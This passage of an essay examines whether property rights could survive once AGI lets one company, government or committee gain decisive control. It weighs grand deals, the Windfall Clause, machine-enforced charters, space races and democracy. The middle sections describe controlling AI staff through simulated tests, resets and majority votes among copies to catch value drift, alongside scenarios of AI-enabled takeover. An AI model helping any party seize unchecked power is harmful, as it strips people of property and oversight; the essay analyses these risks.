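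His argument is better at showing that a one-man coup is hard than at showing that shareholders are safe. A company's leaders and its government might agree to favour themselves without any secret conspiracy. Two obvious ways to divide the gains would be by shareholdings or equally among themselves, and the equal split would leave outside shareholders with nothing.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write in 2025, has an ending that falls between the two positions. A committee of company leaders and government officials controls the most capable AIs. Stock markets soar and people with the right AI investments become extremely rich, but even the richest rank below the committee members. Alexander thinks the committee might keep money in use for some of the same reasons that governments do now. The critic could accept this ending and still say that the investors own nothing securely,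 because the committee could take their fortunes whenever it chose.

### Bargains made before anyone has won

People who expect a contest for control could try to agree on how to divide property before they know who will win. In a "grand deal", the governments and companies competing to build the most powerful AI would promise to share the results, whoever came first.

Suppose two equally matched rivals can either split the world's resources evenly or compete for all of them. Each values a fraction s of the resources at √s, so each extra slice is worth less than the one before. A guaranteed half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. Competing gives each rival an even chance of getting everything or nothing, which is worth 0.50 on average. Both therefore prefer the split, and each would accept any guaranteed share above a quarter rather than compete.

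The rivals needn't be equal. One with an 80% chance of winning would accept any guaranteed share above 64%, and its opponent any share above 4%, which leaves almost a third of the world to bargain over. A rival that wanted as many telescopes as possible would be harder to persuade, because it would value half of everything at 0.50, the same as the coin toss. It would agree only to avoid the losses the contest would cause.

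Once the contest is over, the winner can keep half, worth 0.71 to it, or break the deal and take everything, worth 1. To deter it, somebody would need at least a 29% chance of stripping it of everything. If the winner has become a singleton, that chance is zero. Rivals who foresee this will expect only the 0.50 they had without a deal, so neither will give up anything to get one. The deal would hold only if the winner wanted to keep its word, or if the rivals had first built machines that would enforce it against either of them. They could also carry out the deal before the contest ended, by sharing the chips and control of the AI so that neither could win alone.

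Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues (2020) made a more modest proposal in *The Windfall Clause*. They suggested that AI companies commit now to giving away a large part of any profits so big that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them. Their example is a yearly profit above 1% of world output, currently a little over $1 trillion. The promise costs a company little when it signs, because the company will probably never earn that much.

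An ordinary court could enforce the clause against a company that was merely very rich, because the company's government would have the police to back the court up. If the company had become the de facto world government, the court would exist by the company's permission. If the company's government had taken control first, that government could make the company pay, but nobody could stop it from keeping the money.

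Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes spreading ownership in advance. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by a government, and people all over the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom argues that this is more practical than an international project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, because it relies on company law and property rights that already work. The proposal also includes stronger corporate governance and measures to make expropriation less likely, though Bostrom calls the model very imperfect.

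This proposal works well while power is still divided. If pension funds and governments in fifty countries held shares in the company, a host government that seized it would anger all of them, and they could retaliate against its investments abroad. After one party had gained final control, foreign shareholders would still have a claim on the profits, but no court could make the ruler honour it. The ruler might even be the company they owned. In that case, their votes would protect them only if the AI, and whoever gave it instructions, still obeyed the result.

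## Whether a market order could, or should, be made permanent

If rivals made a bargain and built machines to enforce it before any of them had won, those machines might hold the winner to it. If the machines never changed their aims and nobody could defeat them, they could protect people's property for as long as they lasted, or equally well enforce a ban on all ownership.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

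Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, makes a detailed case that such machines are possible. It assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that people with that technology could build an institution that pursued almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

The institution would have to remember its goals exactly. Writing isn't enough, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never saw. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was a copy of a human mind or an AI that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant. Machines could also keep many copies of every record and correct each one every year to match the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance per year of an error in any given binary digit,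 the majority of three copies has about a 0.03% chance per year of being wrong about that digit. With 21 copies, a record of a million digits could last a million years with about one chance in 30,000 of a lasting mistake. An earthquake could destroy several copies at once, so the institution would keep them far apart.

The institution would also need staff who shared its goals. Human officials always have some other desires, such as status or survival. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest testing AI staff in simulated crises, inspecting their internal workings and often resetting them to a state that had already passed the tests. Several copies of an AI could vote on hard decisions, so the rest would outvote a single copy whose values had drifted. Nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI the intended goals reliably, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the problem would be easier for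 an institution without rivals, because it could use slow and expensive methods and would not need machines much more capable than people.

Finally, a world institution would have to avoid being overthrown. Past governments have fallen to foreign armies and to coups by their own soldiers, or changed course after a leader died. An institution with loyal, unageing machines for soldiers would face none of these dangers, but it might have to watch its subjects. At the 2022 prices that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, it cost $10 an hour to run about as much computing power as a human brain uses. Using that much to watch each of eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade. If that continued, after 20 years the bill would be less than a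 fifth of today's world output.

They doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for parts of space it didn't yet control. Even this would limit ownership, since people couldn't freely buy starships.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more confident about storing goals and preventing revolts than about keeping the machines' values fixed. They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could avoid new problems by giving up economic growth and new technology. Over billions of years, it might meet a stronger alien civilisation. They claim only that this is feasible, and they acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution that its founders couldn't later change.

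Goldstein and Salib object that no institution in history has had the uncontested dominance that the argument requires. They see no obvious path to such dominance if AGI emerges in liberal democracies, whose political systems are designed to prevent it. This is a good reason to doubt that a singleton will form, but it has no bearing on what one could do if it did, because a singleton has such dominance by definition.

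### A charter for property

*AGI and Lock-in* mentions that a libertarian group might want very long-lasting limits on interference with people's freedom. It doesn't discuss a property charter, but the same methods could be applied to ownership. For example, a charter could cap taxes at 20% of income and forbid the ruler to take property without compensation. The machines that run the police, the army and the land registry would refuse any order that broke it, so a dictator who wanted someone's farm would have nobody to seize it for him. If savers trusted the machines completely, the expropriation hazard would be zero, and the return they required in the earlier example would fall from 14.4% a year to 3%.

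But a dictator who can't overrule the machines no longer rules, because the machines have decisive control. Owners would be safe from him but exposed to any mistake in how the machines interpreted the charter. They would also need to be sure that he hadn't kept a secret way to override it. Trust might come even more slowly than it did in England after 1688, because lenders there could watch Parliament at work, whereas very few subjects could check the inner workings of an AI.

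The same machinery could just as well enforce an order without private property. Its charter could make the ruler the owner of everything, or give each person a daily ration and punish anyone who swapped it. Which order it preserved would depend on what the founders wanted when they built it.

Olson's revenue-seeking ruler would have little reason to grant a charter protecting owners. Machines that could enforce the charter could probably also do most of the subjects' jobs, so the ruler would depend less on their work for revenue. Owners would have a better chance of getting a charter from rivals who didn't yet know which of them would win, or from a ruler who valued ownership for its own sake.

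### Amendments and cases nobody foresaw

Machines that permanently maintain an institution could still allow its rules to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. The machines would then stop coups but carry out the result of a referendum.

Owners would be only as safe as the procedure for amending the charter. If a simple majority could repeal its protections, and the chance of repeal was 1% each year, the protections would have a 37% chance of surviving a century and less than a 1% chance of surviving five centuries. If every subject had to agree to a change, repeal would be almost impossible, but so would correcting a mistake, because one person who profited from a badly drafted clause could keep it in force forever.

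Most savers have little to gain from a permanent promise. To someone who discounts the future at 3% a year, an asset's earnings more than a century from now make up only about 5% of its present value. A charter that a majority could change only with a hundred years' notice would therefore give her nearly all the security of a permanent one, and later generations could still correct it. Such a charter would be worth less to people who expected to live for thousands of years or who didn't discount the future.

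Goldstein and Salib raise a similar question about AI-backed bargains in general. They ask why anyone would prefer the longest and strongest commitments when contracts, laws and elections already let people make commitments of different lengths and strengths. Inside a singleton, people would have a reason to, because ordinary contracts and laws don't bind the ruler. That is a reason to make the commitment strong, but a strong commitment can still have an end date.

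A charter's founders would also fail to foresee some cases. Suppose the charter protects farmland, and centuries later a company builds solar collectors in space that put a farm in permanent shade. Nothing will grow there, but the company hasn't touched the land, so it's unclear whether it has taken the farmer's property. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could start fresh copies of a stored judge, tell each the facts in a different order, and see whether they reached the same verdict. Less-informed copies could check that the better-informed ones hadn't abandoned the original principles.

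If the judges still disagreed, the institution could choose a safe compromise, such as making the company pay the farmer. It could also try to avoid hard cases by banning the technologies and philosophical research that produce them. That would keep the meaning of ownership clear but give up the new products and methods that are among the best reasons for having private businesses.

### Fixed rules and changing shares

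Even a charter that worked perfectly wouldn't preserve the initial distribution of wealth. Suppose two families have equal fortunes, both invested at 5% a year. One reinvests all of its return, while the other spends a fifth, so its fortune grows at 4%. The first family is about 2.6 times as rich after a century and about 120 times as rich after 500 years. By then the second family's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to less than 1%, though nobody has stolen anything or broken a contract.

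A founder who wanted ownership to stay widespread would therefore have to write that into the charter too. A small tax would be enough. If the ruler collected 1% of both fortunes every year and divided the money equally between the two families, the first would never become more than about 2.3 times as rich as the second. Both families could plan for the tax because they would know about it from the start.

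One reason Bostrom gives for wanting a singleton is to avoid extreme inequality. He is mainly worried that a state or small group will gain a decisive lead in technology and use it to take an enormous share of the world's resources. A singleton formed before that happened might share the benefits more fairly. But if it then protected every fortune absolutely, a similar concentration could develop over a few centuries through thrift alone.

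The two families also illustrate Bostrom's worry about harmful evolutionary pressures. Competition favours whatever grows fastest, which may not be what makes life worth living. In this example, the family that never listens to music ends up owning almost everything. If businesses and artificial agents competed in the same way, those that spent nothing on their own enjoyment would gradually displace the rest. Bostrom says that a singleton could prevent this by changing which traits succeed. It might tax reinvestment more heavily than spending, or guarantee every subject an income that could not be sold or seized for debt. These measures would restrict property rights but leave most trade alone.

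### The race for space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models the colonisation race that Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources, and then launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so whoever reaches one first keeps it. Colonists want different things, and each colony acts independently.

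If this goes on for long enough, the fastest colonists will hold the frontier. Others will overtake any colony that stops to enjoy its star. At the very front, on average only one of the seeds launched from each oasis survives to found another colony, so the losses between stars cancel out the growth at them. In Hanson's model, the race also wastes large amounts of resources by leaving them unused behind the frontier, because stragglers hurry to catch up and don't stop for slow projects.

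The result depends on weak coordination, as Hanson (2008) later emphasised. It also depends more on missing property rights than on markets. A ruler that assigned ownership of the stars before anyone set out would remove the main reason to race. Hanson assumed that nobody could enforce such claims against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. But a singleton could control launches, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that every expedition could carry the same unchanging values and agreed methods for settling disputes. The ruler's law would then apply wherever the ships went.

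Much would depend on how the ruler assigned ownership. Goldstein and Salib defend dividing space into clear, individual, medium-sized holdings, even if the first to arrive get to keep them. They argue that common ownership weakens the incentive to use resources well. Splitting everything equally among everyone would create so many tiny claims that anyone with a large project would have to bargain with countless owners, any of whom could hold out for more. They add that early claims needn't determine who ends up with the resources. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today.

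Trade can move a star from its first owner to someone who will use it better, but it can't recover the fuel burned in the race to claim it. Suppose ten equally capable companies race for a star system worth £100 billion. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so each is willing to spend up to £10 billion on faster ships, and together they could spend as much as the system is worth. If the ruler auctioned the title before anyone launched, the winner could travel at a sensible speed, and the winning bid would go to the treasury. An auction would also create the clear, medium-sized holdings that Goldstein and Salib want. Like a race, it would favour people who were already rich.

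There is some reason to hold the auctions soon, because the expansion of the universe carries more of it out of reach every year.

Another option is to delay the decision. The philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then spend a long time working out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib reply that the economy would keep growing in the meantime. At 3% a year, output would be more than 360 times larger after two centuries, so a reflection that long would have to hold back growth to keep people's options open. This is a strong objection to freezing a whole economy, but a much weaker one to a singleton that left farms and workshops alone and only delayed selling distant galaxies.

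### Trade between people with different values

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives a moral reason to keep exchange going. It assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that nearly everyone will come to agree on what that value is and want to pursue it. They think the most likely route to a very good future is for some people to work out what is valuable and then bargain with everyone else.

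Bargaining can work well when people want different things. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups that differ in patience or tolerance for risk could also trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligent advisers would find many more such deals than people do today, and that contracts could become impossible to break.

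Groups that both want as much as possible of the same resources for different purposes would find it much harder to strike a deal. Goldstein and Salib answer that even these groups could gain from specialising. One civilisation could research rocket engines while the other worked on computers, and both would then reach more of the universe before it moved out of range. That is right as long as useful discoveries remain. But a ruler that owned everything could give the two research projects to different teams of its own machines, so it wouldn't need a trading partner.

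Threats are another obstacle. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can demand money from him by threatening to mistreat a great many of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that carrying out even a small number of such threats could destroy much of the future's value, particularly if suffering counts for more than happiness. They aren't sure that separate groups would ever agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats. A singleton could impose one without their agreement, but nobody could stop the singleton from making threats of its own.

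Concentrated power also makes it less likely that anyone taking part in the bargaining has the right values. If one person in a thousand had them, a dictator chosen at random would have a 0.1% chance of having them. A random committee of twelve would have about a 1.2% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 10,000 would almost certainly include one. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that surprisingly many readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator would probably arrive at the right values after enough reflection. They disagree, because he might not want to reflect, or might reach the right conclusion and not care.

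In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, his summary of the essay, MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5–10% of the best that is feasible. He says that trade and compromise are a good reason to put it comfortably above 1%, and notes that his estimate sets aside the risk of futures with extreme suffering.

People with unusual values can only bargain if they have something to offer, which is a good argument for wide ownership within a singleton. A dictator who wanted only the Milky Way would lose nothing by letting a minority have the other galaxies, but if he already owned them, the minority would have to ask for them as a gift. Moorhouse and MacAskill say concentrated power could prevent compromise, but they don't explain how people would keep anything to bargain with once power was concentrated.

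### What separate owners would not pay for

Secure ownership and free trade can still leave everyone much worse off than they could be. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with happy civilisations. A galaxy full of copies is worth 1,000 to its owner and nothing to anyone else. A galaxy full of happy civilisations is worth 1 to each of the million people, whoever owns it.

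Each owner gets 1,000 if everyone makes copies and a million if everyone creates happy civilisations. But whatever the others do, an owner gains 999 by filling her own galaxy with copies instead. All of them have this incentive, so they may all end up with 1,000. Forethought calls the happy civilisations a moral public good, something that many people want to exist for moral reasons but that each would rather have somebody else provide.

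Better contracts may not solve this. People can refuse to sign and still enjoy knowing that the civilisations exist. With advanced technology, they could even alter their own minds to stop wanting them, leaving no reason to contribute. Forethought was at first optimistic about voluntary deals but found the problem surprisingly hard to solve. It notes that governments have historically paid for such goods by forcing people to contribute.

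Even a low tax can make a large difference. If every owner had to give up a tenth of her galaxy for happy civilisations, each would get 900 from her copies and 100,000 from the civilisations, about a hundred times what she gets without the tax. A permanent charter that banned all taxes would rule out this gain, even though every owner would vote for the tax. This is the best reason in this literature for not making property rights absolute. It applies even if the owners are fairly selfish, as long as each cares a little about the same thing.

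The benefit disappears when ownership is concentrated. In the example, contributing to happy civilisations is worthwhile only if more than 1,000 people take part. A dictator who owned all million galaxies would get a billion from copies of himself and only a million from happy civilisations, so he would make the copies. Forethought allows one exception, though few people would want to rely on it. The dictator might choose differently if he believed that many similar rulers existed elsewhere in a vast universe and that his own choice was evidence of theirs.

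Forethought acknowledges that its result depends on what people are like. Some may give a fixed share of their wealth to good causes regardless of how much those causes achieve, so coordination wouldn't make them give more. People might also agree on something worthless or cruel. Forethought tentatively recommends spreading power widely but letting a government tax people to fund shared goods they vote for. That assumes voters control the government. In a singleton, the office that could collect a tenth of every galaxy could also keep it for itself, and the recommendation includes no safeguard against this.

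### Markets under permanent democracy

Goldstein and Salib want markets and democratic government to last into the far future. They compare institutions by the results they tend to produce, without aiming for any particular final state. To show why, they imagine a small group with good morals that could try to seize power and steer society. Success would achieve half of the greatest possible value, but the group has only a 20% chance of success, so its plan would achieve 10% on average. A liberal society that reliably achieved 45% would be the better choice. The figures are invented, and a 95% chance of success would make the group's plan better, but the example shows how confident someone would have to be before giving up a decent liberal order for a chance at a better one.

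Part of their case for democracy concerns what leaders spend money on. A leader with £1 billion who needs only 1,000 supporters can give each of them £1 million. If she needs 50 million supporters, the same money is only £20 each, and she would win more support by building flood defences worth £100 to each person. Democracies should therefore provide more public goods. The argument works only if her supporters can remove her. A dictator ruling a singleton might need no supporters at all. If a world republic's government controlled an army of machines, voters could remove it only if the machines obeyed the election result.

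The same condition affects Goldstein and Salib's argument that democracy makes promises believable. They draw on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model, in which the rich promise to share their wealth when the poor threaten to revolt. The poor expect the rich to break this promise once the danger has passed, so the rich give them the vote, which is hard to take back. Goldstein and Salib accept that elites would have less reason to share if revolt became impossible, but reply that cheap new weapons could make citizens more dangerous and that AI agents might have demands of their own. These replies are reasonable for a world of ordinary states, but they don't apply to a singleton, which by definition can defeat every internal threat.

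They also dispute *Gradual Disempowerment*'s comparison between AI and oil. They argue that a government funded by taxes on privately owned AI would still depend on its citizens, because the owners could shut down their machines or refuse to pay. But the owners could do this only if the government was unable to seize the machines and run them itself.

Error correction is a better argument for democracy under a singleton. Voters can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in the far future, when policy will be more uncertain and long-lived rulers could keep their mistakes in place for longer. A singleton would need error correction more than any existing state does, since no foreign rival would expose its failures. If people with nothing to sell were starving under a property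 charter, for example, only someone inside the order could change it.

Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that democracy would need some entrenched rules to keep working. If every AI had a vote, anyone who could afford enough computing power could buy an election by making a million AIs that shared her opinions. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping AIs' total share of the vote, or denying the vote to AIs that merely do what a particular person tells them. They think many of these rules would have to be protected from change by an ordinary majority.

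Goldstein and Salib therefore disagree with *AGI and Lock-in* less than it first appears. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman include democratic decision-making among the goals they say machines could preserve. A singleton's founders could have machines guarantee elections permanently and leave most rules about property to the voters. That would let voters correct errors, but Goldstein and Salib don't say who would persuade a ruler that had already won to accept this arrangement.

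Permanent elections would also protect some owners much better than others. Goldstein and Salib consider a democracy in which one private company owns all the AI that does the work. They say voters would find it politically easy to expropriate the company and share out the proceeds, and they regard this outcome as stable, although it would slow growth. If most voters owned a home or a small shop, they would have good reason to keep those safe from seizure. But a permanent democracy would give the company no lasting security, because the voters who ruled would gain from taking its machines.
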